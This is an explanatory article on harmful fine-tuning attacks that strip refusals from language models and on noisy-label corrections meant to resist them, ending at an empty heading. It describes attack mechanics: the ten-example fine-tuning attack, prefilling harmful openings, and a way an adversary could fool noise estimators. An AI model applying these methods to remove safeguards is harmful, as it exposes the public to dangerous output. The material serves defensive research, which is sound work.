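# Training language models to resist harmful or noisy training outputs, and whether the robustness transfers to new attacks

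## How models learn from completions, and what harmful ones do

A large language model learns to answer requests largely by imitation. Developers train it on prompts paired with example answers, adjusting its parameters until it tends to give similar answers. If some of the examples get facts wrong or help with requests the model should refuse, the model learns to do that as well. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model on imperfect data without teaching it the data's faults, and for ways to make a model resist harmful training later on. They have also had to ask how far this resistance extends, because a model that resists one set of harmful examples may still be vulnerable to a different set, a longer training run, or a cleverly written prompt that involves no training.

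### The training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; to write an answer it picks one, appends it and repeats. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that already has this ability and trains it further on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$, the answer text that the trainer wants it to produce. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write as a sum over the completion's tokens:

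$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the $t$-th token given the prompt and the completion's earlier tokens. If a completion has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

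Training moves in small steps. At each step the trainer draws a batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction of parameter change that would raise its loss fastest), averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little the other way. For a batch of two, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla \ell_1 + \nabla \ell_2\right)$$

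Now suppose both prompts are the same dangerous request, but the completion refuses in example 1 and complies in example 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can reduce the model to a single score $z$ that sets its probability of refusing, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient is $p - 1$ for the refusing example and $p$ for the complying one. For a well-behaved model with $p = 0.98$, these are −0.02 and +0.98. Their average, +0.48, pushes $z$ down, towards compliance. After enough steps, the model settles at $p = 0.5$, the share of refusals in the data.

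The harmful example dominates the training update because the model gave it a low probability. A correct answer on an unfamiliar subject would have just as large an effect if its probability were equally low, since nothing in the formula distinguishes the two. In statistical terms, the harmful completion is a noisy label, meaning a recorded target that differs from the correct one.

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer, which on GPT-3 cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when configured correctly. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with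 very different structure, so a defence that works against one still needs to be tested against the other.

### What safety training changes

Developers use the same procedure to teach refusal, fine-tuning the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They usually add preference-based methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Both kinds of training make the model more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

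Safety training seems to change little beyond the first few tokens of a model's answer. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. Its share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the two models' probabilities token by token along harmful answers, and the gap was widest at the first few tokens.

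They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People who write example refusals have no reason to begin an answer with harmful content and then switch to refusing, so the data contain almost no examples of recovery. How shallow the alignment is depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, its staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

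### The ten-example finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration that fine-tuning can remove refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10 harmful question-and-answer pairs for five epochs, then tested each model on 330 other harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point harm scale. It gave the worst grade to 88.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, up from 1.8% before fine-tuning, and to 50.0% of Llama's, up from 0.3%. With 100 training examples, the figures were 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-example run cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama. The test instructions did not overlap with the training data, so memorised answers cannot explain the result, and the models had become more likely to comply with harmful instructions in general.

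Training on ordinary data also made the models somewhat less safe. One pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

The 2024 work on shallow alignment helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest losses and gradients were on the opening tokens of the harmful answers, where safety training had made compliance least likely. Those tokens therefore had a disproportionate effect on the updates, as in the two-example batch above.

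Newer models share the weakness of the two 2023 models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched over training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that rates how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Scores averaged 0.82 after full-parameter fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 after LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, so an attacker can do nearly as much damage with LoRA, which takes less compute. In a smaller follow-up, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter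 Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples raised its score to 0.93. All of these models have public weights, so the results are little evidence about a closed model whose provider screens the training data.

The internal effects of such training are less clear. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. If so, fine-tuning has broken the link between recognising harm and refusing, but has not removed the recognition.

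### How the damage builds up during a run

The before-and-after figures don't show how the model changes during training. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) track three quantities as they fine-tune a Llama-2-7B model that had learned to refuse harmful prompts. Harmful training loss is the loss on the harmful completions in the training set, harmful test loss is the loss on harmful completions the model never trained on, and the harmful score is the percentage of harmful prompts for which a moderation model flags the model's answer.

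On purely harmful data, the training loss falls steeply as the model fits its examples. The test loss also falls, which is worrying because it means the model is getting better at producing harmful answers that weren't in its training data. The harmful score rises over the same steps. When the researchers instead trained on SST2, a dataset of sentences to classify by positive or negative sentiment, the score hardly moved and the harmful training loss rose slightly. This doesn't quite fit the Alpaca result. One plausible reason is that training on Alpaca reinforces compliance with all sorts of open-ended requests, while training on SST2 reinforces only one narrow kind of labeling.

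The curves come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, a paper on a defence whose undefended baseline also shows what happens when harmful examples make up only part of the data. The team fine-tuned on 1,000 examples in total and varied the harmful share:

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score (%) | Accuracy on SST2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 93.1 |
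| 15% | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 92.9 |

From 5% upwards the accuracy barely changes, so a customer who checks only whether the model does its job would notice nothing wrong. The amount of data matters as well as the share. With 10% harmful examples, the score rose from 13.6 at 500 examples to 74.0 at 2,000. The number of passes stayed at 20, so more examples also meant more updates, and the two effects can't be separated in this experiment. Fifty harmful examples in a thousand did less here than ten harmful examples alone had done in 2023, but the Booster runs also used LoRA and a learning rate one-fifth as large. The ten-example result is specific to its settings and doesn't establish a general threshold.

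The survey also reports the model's loss on the refusals from its safety training. This loss rises with the share of harmful examples in the training data, so the model becomes less likely to produce those refusals as it learns to give harmful answers. Some defences therefore try to preserve the refusals, while others try to slow the learning of harmful answers.

### Who controls the training

The same harmful completion can reach a model in different circumstances, and a developer's options for dealing with it depend on who holds the data and who runs the training.

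| Situation | Who chooses the data | Who runs the training | Where the developer can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly collected data | A developer with no ill intent | The same developer | Data cleaning and the training method |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer | The provider | Filtering, the training method, checks afterwards |
| Open-weight model | The attacker | The attacker | Only before release |
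| Prompt attack | No new data | Nobody; the parameters stay fixed | Earlier training, filters on inputs and outputs |

In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains its own model on data that a customer uploads, some of which may be harmful. In their survey, Huang and colleagues consider accidental uploads the more common case. They also describe a hostile customer who wants the provider's servers to produce harmful text so that the provider is liable for it. Providers can screen uploads, but filters vary widely in how much they catch. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 of 100 harmful answers, while GPT-4 as judge flagged all of them. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples with no overtly harmful content. These passed every filter, yet fine-tuning on them removed most of the model's refusals. According to the survey, providers have since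 adopted stronger filters, and attackers have turned to data in which harmful content is hidden or absent.

An open-weight model's parameters are public, so its developer cannot screen the data others fine-tune it on or alter their training runs. As Hossain and colleagues point out, any protection has to be in the weights at release.

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, changes a model's input rather than its parameters, but it exploits some of the same weakness as a fine-tuning attack. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let safety-trained models continue, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer. Fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of those opening tokens, while this attack supplies the tokens directly. There is therefore some reason to hope that a defence against one kind of attack might help against the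 other.

### What the measures count

Researchers mainly report harm as a harmful score or an attack success rate (ASR). The harmful score, defined above, depends on a moderation model. For the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues computed it on 1,000 instructions from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions. ASR is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. The survey lists papers that give the same quantity different names or measure it with a moderation model, a GPT-4 judge or a search for stock refusal phrases. An 88.8% that counts only the worst of five grades is therefore not directly comparable with a 33.7% from a moderation model.

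A useless model can easily score low on harm, so the other measures check whether a defence leaves the model useful. Accuracy on the user's task shows whether fine-tuning still teaches what the user wanted. General capability, often tested with MMLU-Pro, shows whether the model has kept its wider knowledge and skill. Measuring it also guards against overstating an attack, because a model that has lost much of its capability may comply with a dangerous request without being much help. When Hossain and colleagues let the search maximise harmfulness with no limit on damage to capability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

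Over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, may explain why the model trained on clean data had the lowest accuracy in the table of harmful shares (81.5%, first row). The Booster team conjecture that safety training had overfitted and left the model refusing harmless questions, but they did not count refusals directly. With the Booster defence, the same clean data gave 92.9% accuracy.

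## Treating a harmful completion as a noisy label

Machine-learning researchers studied wrong labels well before they trained chatbots, mostly in classifiers for images or short texts. They found that a trainer who knows how often each kind of error occurs can train an accurate classifier without knowing which labels are wrong. Whether this also works for harmful completions depends on how the errors arise.

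### A model of the errors

Suppose each prompt $x$ has a right answer $y$, and the dataset holds a recorded answer $\tilde y$ that may differ from it. Classification theory needs a fixed list of possible answers, so for now we can sort completions into two classes, refuse and comply. A transition matrix $T$ gives the probability of each error:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

Row $i$ of $T$ gives the probability of each recorded answer for prompts whose right answer is $i$, so every row sums to 1. If all the recorded answers are correct, $T$ is the identity matrix.

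Noise is symmetric when every class has the same error rate and the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, as they would if an annotator sometimes clicked at random. It is class-conditional when the rates depend on the right answer. Annotators who can't tell two dog breeds apart will confuse those breeds with each other but not with trucks. Noise is instance-dependent when the rates also vary by prompt, so each prompt has its own matrix $T(x)$. Annotators might catch every request for bomb-making instructions and miss many requests for help with tax fraud, although the right answer to both is a refusal.

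Symmetric noise is the mildest of these. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that it leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, so a large model with enough data should still rank the right answer first. This is less reassuring for a language model, because it usually samples its answers instead of always giving the top-ranked one. A model that refuses with probability 0.8 ranks refusal first but still complies one time in five, and someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of at least one compliant answer.

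### Correcting the loss

Take a dataset in which the right answer to every harmful prompt is a refusal, but 20% of the records for those prompts show compliance. The records for harmless prompts are all correct. With refusal as the first class, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $r$ be the model's probability of refusing a harmful prompt. Under training with plain cross-entropy, $r$ converges to the share of refusals in the records, as in the previous section, so $r = 0.8$ and the trained model complies 20% of the time.

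Patrini and colleagues' forward correction passes the model's prediction through $T$ before comparing it with the record. The model's own output $\hat p$ then stands for the right answer, and the loss for a record of class $i$ is

$$\ell^{\rightarrow} = -\log \sum_j T_{ji}\, \hat p(y = j \mid x)$$

In the example, the predicted probability of a refusing record is $0.8r$. The predicted probability of a complying record is $1-0.8r$, the sum of $0.2r$ for errors on prompts the model would refuse and $1-r$ for prompts it would comply with. The average loss is $-0.8\log(0.8r) - 0.2\log(1-0.8r)$, which is lowest when the predicted shares match the recorded ones. That requires $0.8r = 0.8$, so $r = 1$ and the model never complies. After training, the developer drops $T$ and uses the model's output directly.

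The gradients explain the difference. In the previous section's one-score model, which refuses with probability 0.98, the plain gradients average +0.18 when 80% of the records are refusals, which pushes the score towards compliance. Forward correction cuts the complying record's gradient from +0.98 to about +0.07, so the average becomes −0.001 and pushes the score very slightly towards refusal. The complying record's gradient shrinks because the corrected loss gives such a record a probability of 0.2 even if the model always refuses, which makes it only weak evidence against refusing.

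In the general case, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the corrected loss is lowest when the predicted distribution of recorded labels equals the true one, $T^\top \hat p = T^\top p$. If $T$ has an inverse, multiplying both sides by the inverse of $T^\top$ gives $\hat p = p$, the distribution of correct labels.

A related method, backward correction, multiplies the vector of losses by $T^{-1}$. In the example, a refusing record then has a loss of $1.25\,\ell(\text{refuse}) - 0.25\,\ell(\text{comply})$ and a complying record has a loss of $\ell(\text{comply})$. Averaging these with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly $\ell(\text{refuse})$, the loss on clean data. This holds for any model at any point in training, so the backward loss is unbiased. Forward correction guarantees only that the minimum is in the same place as for the clean loss. It still usually did better in practice,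 and Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical trouble or that the backward loss is harder to optimise.

They tested both corrections on images with artificial label errors, such as a 2 labeled as a 7. The table gives the accuracy of three networks when 60% of the labels in each affected class were wrong.

| Images | No added noise (%) | Noise, plain loss (%) | Noise, forward correction with true $T$ (%) | Noise, forward correction with estimated $T$ (%) |
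|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 87.8 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

Forward correction undid nearly all the damage when it used the true noise matrix, even though wrong labels outnumbered right ones in the affected classes. The benefit shrank when the matrix had to be estimated, and on CIFAR-100 the corrected network did slightly worse than the uncorrected one.

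To estimate $T$, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they find the example that this network assigns to the class most confidently and use its predicted probabilities as a row of $T$. This works if the example is perfect, meaning that its true class is certain, because any probability on other classes must then come from labelling errors. For refusals, a perfect example would be a request that the model should clearly refuse. If the noisy model complies with that request 20% of the time, the first row of $T$ is (0.8, 0.2).

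Without this assumption, the same records are also consistent with there being no errors and compliance being the right answer a fifth of the time.

### When the data cannot reveal the right answer

Now take a dataset of 1,000 records, with 800 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, in which every record shows compliance. The noise rate is 20% overall, but on harmful prompts it is 100%. The matrix becomes

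$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows of $T$ are identical, so the records look the same whether the right answer is to refuse or to comply. $T$ therefore has no inverse, and the forward-corrected loss on a complying record is $-\log 1 = 0$ whatever the model predicts. Training on that record teaches the model nothing about harmful prompts. Even if $T$ is known exactly, the right answer is statistically unidentifiable, because the 1,000 records would be the same whether all 200 requests deserve refusal or none do.

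Fine-tuning attacks usually include no correct refusals of requests similar to the harmful ones, because nobody who uploads harmful examples to a fine-tuning service has a reason to add them. The ten-example attack described earlier contained none. A corrected loss can therefore completely remove the faults in one dataset that is 20 per cent harmful and be useless on another, so the overall percentage doesn't show whether the correction will work.

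The missing information has to come from outside the dataset. One source is a trusted set, a small collection of prompts with answers that someone has checked. It includes the right responses to some harmful prompts, and the model has to generalise to the rest. Another source is the aligned model from before fine-tuning, whose refusals are evidence about the right answers, though only as reliable as that model. A developer can also stipulate that a refusal is the right answer to every prompt that a classifier marks as harmful, but any mistake by the classifier then becomes a new label error. Methods that give suspect examples less weight or new labels draw on the same sources.

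### From two classes to whole completions

A real completion is a string of tokens, and the theory has to say what a wrong label is at each step. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, treat the choice of each token as a classification problem whose classes are the whole vocabulary. The forward-corrected loss keeps its form, with a separate matrix $T_t$ at each position $t$:

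$$-\log \sum_j T_{t,ji}\; \pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, $T_t$ has about 10 billion entries, too many to estimate from a small set of examples. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal. A diagonal matrix whose rows sum to 1 is the identity, so they fit a set of token weights rather than error probabilities. They want to adapt a closed model whose parameters they can't change, so they treat its broad training data as the noisy labels and a customer's own text as the clean ones. A small second model learns the token weights from the customer's text, and at each step its output multiplies the closed model's probabilities. The approach beat their baselines on four text-generation datasets, but they didn't design it to keep harmful completions out of a model.

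A matrix for each position also misdescribes how completions go wrong. In Hiranandani and colleagues' noise model, one token changes while the tokens before it stay the same. In a harmful completion, the opening differs from a refusal and the rest follows naturally from that opening. For example, no refusal in the dataset begins with "Sure, here is", so every record with that opening goes on to comply, even if only 20% of the records are harmful. The right continuation, breaking off to refuse, never occurs, so the matrix rows coincide from this point on, although they differed at the first token.

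Forward correction on the opening tokens could therefore teach a model to begin with a refusal, but not to recover from a compliant beginning. Qi and colleagues' attack exploits that weakness by supplying the opening of the response.

### Flipped preference pairs

Preference data can be wrong in a different way, when the annotator marks the worse of two answers as the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without building a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $w$ and rejected answer $l$, the loss is

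$$L(w,l) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of $w$ relative to that of $l$.

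Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that each pair has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. They replace the loss with

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check that this is unbiased, take a pair whose true order is $w$ over $l$. The dataset shows it correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

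$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(w,l) + \varepsilon \hat L(l,w) = \frac{\left[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\right] L(w,l)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(w,l)$$

The terms in $L(l,w)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The new loss is another case of backward correction, using a symmetric matrix with $1-\varepsilon$ on the diagonal and $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the rows of the matrix are identical and the formula divides by zero.

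Suppose $w$ is always the better answer but annotators reverse 20% of the pairs. Plain DPO then converges to a model that gives $w$ an 80% chance of winning. Conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic, adds the reversed loss and converges to 68%, while robust DPO subtracts that loss and keeps moving the probability towards 100%.

Robust DPO needs more data as the flip rate rises. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ pairs, $d$ parameters and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$. Keeping the bound fixed takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% as with clean data, and 25 times as many at 40%. In their tests on film reviews and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, robust DPO withstood injected flips better than plain or conservative DPO.

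Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) had less success with robust DPO. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, they reversed 40% of the pairs in a multilingual dialogue dataset and asked GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. An 8-billion-parameter model won 57.4% of comparisons after robust DPO and 58.0% after plain DPO, so the correction did not help. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, reached 63.1%.

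The robust loss requires the flip rate, which developers seldom know. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, while Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO estimates it from the noisy data alone. Hölder-DPO assumes that a correctly trained model would assign very low probability to flipped pairs. If so, a loss that gives improbable pairs almost no influence effectively fits only the clean data, and the clean share can then be calculated. On film reviews, the estimate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, it was 24% under the default setting and 41% under another, so the estimate depends on a parameter that nobody can tune without already knowing the rate.

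The method estimated an error rate of about 25% in Anthropic's dialogues with no flips added. Fujisawa and colleagues read suspect pairs by hand and found that when a prompt called for refusal, both answers often gave the information anyway. Swapping two such answers doesn't produce a correct label, since neither is the right answer. If one of the answers is a refusal, the pair holds more information than a single completion does. Even if annotators reversed every such pair, a developer who knew this could swap them all back.

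A single flip rate is also unrealistic, because annotators agree on some comparisons much more than on others. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the rate vary by example and note that such rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. They work with reward models, which score single answers, and set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. A small network learns to predict each example's error rates so that the corrected labels match the clean ones among similar prompts and answers. The predicted rates then go into an unbiased loss like the one above, with a separate matrix for each example.

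On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers rated for severity of harm, a reward model trained on the noisy labels explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels. Correcting for the noise with a single error rate raised this to 69%, and using a separate rate for each example raised it to 80%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from modelling which examples were likely to be mislabelled. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, and its safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 0.665 to 0.794. However, the noise was artificial. Pan and colleagues set each example's error rate using another reward model's prediction, so the rates followed a pattern that a small network could plausibly learn.

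### What noise does in practice

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu and colleagues (2023) estimated that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong across 11 real safety datasets. This average doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one kind of prompt, which determines whether a corrected loss can remove their effect.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the effect of noisy training data when the loss is not corrected for it. The experiments cover three small or older models and three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. To add label noise, the researchers reversed a review's rating, replaced an answer with one from another question, or replaced a translation with an unrelated French sentence. Reviews are scored by accuracy, questions by F1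 (word overlap with the correct answer), and translations by BLEU (phrase overlap with a reference translation).

| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
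| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Typing and grammar mistakes in the prompts mostly changed scores by a point or two, sometimes for the better. Wrong answers lowered scores much more, at least on reviews and questions. Some of the figures are hard to explain, such as Llama-2's 95.1 at 30% noise and its dip to 52.2 on questions, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

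The review results are worse than large-sample theory would suggest. With fewer than half the ratings reversed, the right rating is still the more common one, so a model with unlimited data would always choose it. Qwen2's fall to 57.7% suggests that real models memorise individual errors. Translation held up much better, perhaps because a model can learn a simple rule from reversed ratings but almost nothing from random French sentences that applies to the next prompt.

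Work on mathematical reasoning supports the idea that learnable errors do more harm. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts whose final answer matches the recorded one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which the model sometimes produces by itself, from "inactive" ones, which it practically never produces. An active label causes training to reinforce a wrong answer, while an inactive label wastes the attempts because none of them match it.

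They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, comparing two kinds of noisy label. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to output, and active labels were the model's own wrong answers. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. With 10% of the problems mislabeled, training raised the average to 44.5% when the labels were inactive and 38.2% when they were active. At 90% noise, the model with inactive labels still scored 36.2%, while the model with active labels fell to 21.7%, below the untrained model. Between 30% and 70% noise, the two were within two points of each other on these benchmarks, but on three tests outside mathematics the active labels did clearly more damage throughout.

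Supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent of the inactive label, because the trainer supplies the completion and the loss pulls the model towards it whether or not the model would have produced it. Harmful completions also resemble active labels because the model can readily write them. A safety-trained model usually still has the knowledge and fluency to comply, so it only has to stop refusing.

### Where the analogy breaks down

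Calling a harmful completion a noisy label describes the basic mechanism of training correctly. But much of what is known about ordinary noise depends on errors being scattered, so applying it to harmful completions can be misleading.

Random label errors pull the parameters in different directions and partly cancel, but harmful completions all train the model to comply with requests it should refuse, so their effects add up. Ten of them were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, whereas ten random mistranslations would hardly have such an effect. Narrow harmful data can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the examples.

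Harmful completions are also well written, so a detector that looks for garbled or off-topic text will miss them. After the opening tokens, the rest of a harmful answer may be quite probable under a capable model. Hölder-DPO, however, depends on bad examples being improbable under a model that has already learned the clean distribution. If every record about a certain kind of request is harmful, nothing in training makes those records improbable, and they end up looking like the clean data.

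Stopping training early is also probably less useful against harmful completions than against noisy labels. It can help with noisy labels because neural networks often learn the correct pattern first and memorise scattered errors later. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' noisy runs, accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose alongside accuracy on the others. Their proof of this relies on two conditions: the right answer must start out more probable than the wrong one, and learning the right answers to correctly labelled problems must also raise the probability of the right answers to the mislabelled ones. A safety-trained model meets the first condition. The second probably fails when a dataset mixes harmless and harmful requests, because the correct records teach the model to comply, while the right answer to the harmful requests is to refuse. The Alpaca result in the previous section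 supports this, since ordinary instruction data by itself made models less safe. Harmful fine-tuning also needs only a handful of gradient steps, which leaves little time to stop.

An adversary makes matters worse because they can choose the error rates. To defeat the estimator that reads $T$ from perfect examples, an attacker could include correct refusals of the most blatant requests and harmful answers to everything subtler. The estimator would take its perfect example from the blatant requests, estimate that refusals are never mislabelled, and apply no correction. Using an average error rate fails in a similar way even without an attacker. Suppose that 40% of the records are wrong on one harmful subject and none are wrong on another of equal size. Forward correction with the average rate of 20% gives a refusal rate $r$ on the first subject that satisfies $0.8r = 0.6$, so $r = 0.75$ and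 the model still complies 25% of the time.

A transition matrix also requires a list of classes and one correct class for each prompt. Yang and colleagues reject transition matrices for open-ended reasoning because wrong answers form an open set with no clear boundaries. Sorting completions into refusals and compliance avoids this problem for blatant requests. But reasonable annotators may disagree about a borderline question on medicines or computer security, so a label that differs from the majority view isn't necessarily an error.

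The unbiasedness proofs for backward correction and robust DPO are algebraic, so most of these complications don't affect them. They hold for fluent and malicious text as long as the stated error rates are right and the matrix has an inverse. Forward correction also needs enough data and a flexible enough model. Each method can be extended to error rates that vary by prompt, as Pan and colleagues do, if the trainer can learn those rates. The results for trainers who don't know the rates are less secure. The guarantee that symmetric noise preserves the top-ranked answer applies only if the errors really are symmetric, and the methods for estimating $T$ or the flip rate can fail when errors concentrate on one kind of prompt.

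The impossibility result holds regardless of how the errors arose. If every recorded answer to a kind of harmful prompt is compliant, the dataset is the same whether it came from a careless data collector or a determined attacker, and no loss function computed from that dataset alone can train the model to refuse.

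## What a method must achieve to be scalable and competitive

Getting information about the right answers from outside the dataset takes human work to check trusted answers and computation to run a second model. A defence that needs few resources and works on a small model may also fail on a larger one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the strict standard that methods of this kind should be secure, competitive and scalable.

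### Christiano's three demands

A secure method works even when someone is trying to make it fail. Christiano asks researchers to imagine that nature picks the least convenient inputs. He accepts that an AI system will perform badly on some of them, but wants it never to respond by actively trying to hurt people. Tests alone can't establish this, because testers only try the inputs they think of, so he also wants an argument for why the method works.

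A competitive method gives developers a system about as capable and efficient as the best one they could build without it. Developers can always avoid building unsafe AI by building something much less capable, so a method should be judged by how much capability and efficiency it sacrifices. Christiano would count a method as a success if its overhead is sublinear. If a developer spends $R$ on a system, including $C(R)$ on alignment, $C(R)/R$ should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. Checking 10,000 answers by hand meets this condition if 10,000 is still enough for larger models. A method that doubles the computation in every training step doesn't, because it uses half the training computation at any model size.

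A scalable method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano's example of an unscalable method is training an agent on a reward that only approximates what people want, which is likely to fail once the agent is sophisticated enough.

He sets such strict demands mainly because people are too optimistic about methods that don't meet them. It's easy to see that a method reduces efficiency, but hard to predict how much it will do so in a future system or when it will stop working. His second reason is competition. If safety reduces efficiency, whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems, and preventing that would take international coordination. Progress could also speed up if AI systems automate much of AI research, leaving little time to repair methods that break.

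Perhaps no method can meet all three demands. Christiano says he has seen no fundamental obstruction, and that if one exists, understanding it would help researchers do better work. The impossibility result in the previous section is a small example of this, since it gives researchers a reason to look for outside information instead of improving the loss function.

The strictest form of security seems out of reach for open-weight models, because someone with enough money can ignore the published weights and train a harmful model from scratch. A more modest aim is to make harmful fine-tuning cost more than the attacker can afford.

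### The immunisation conditions

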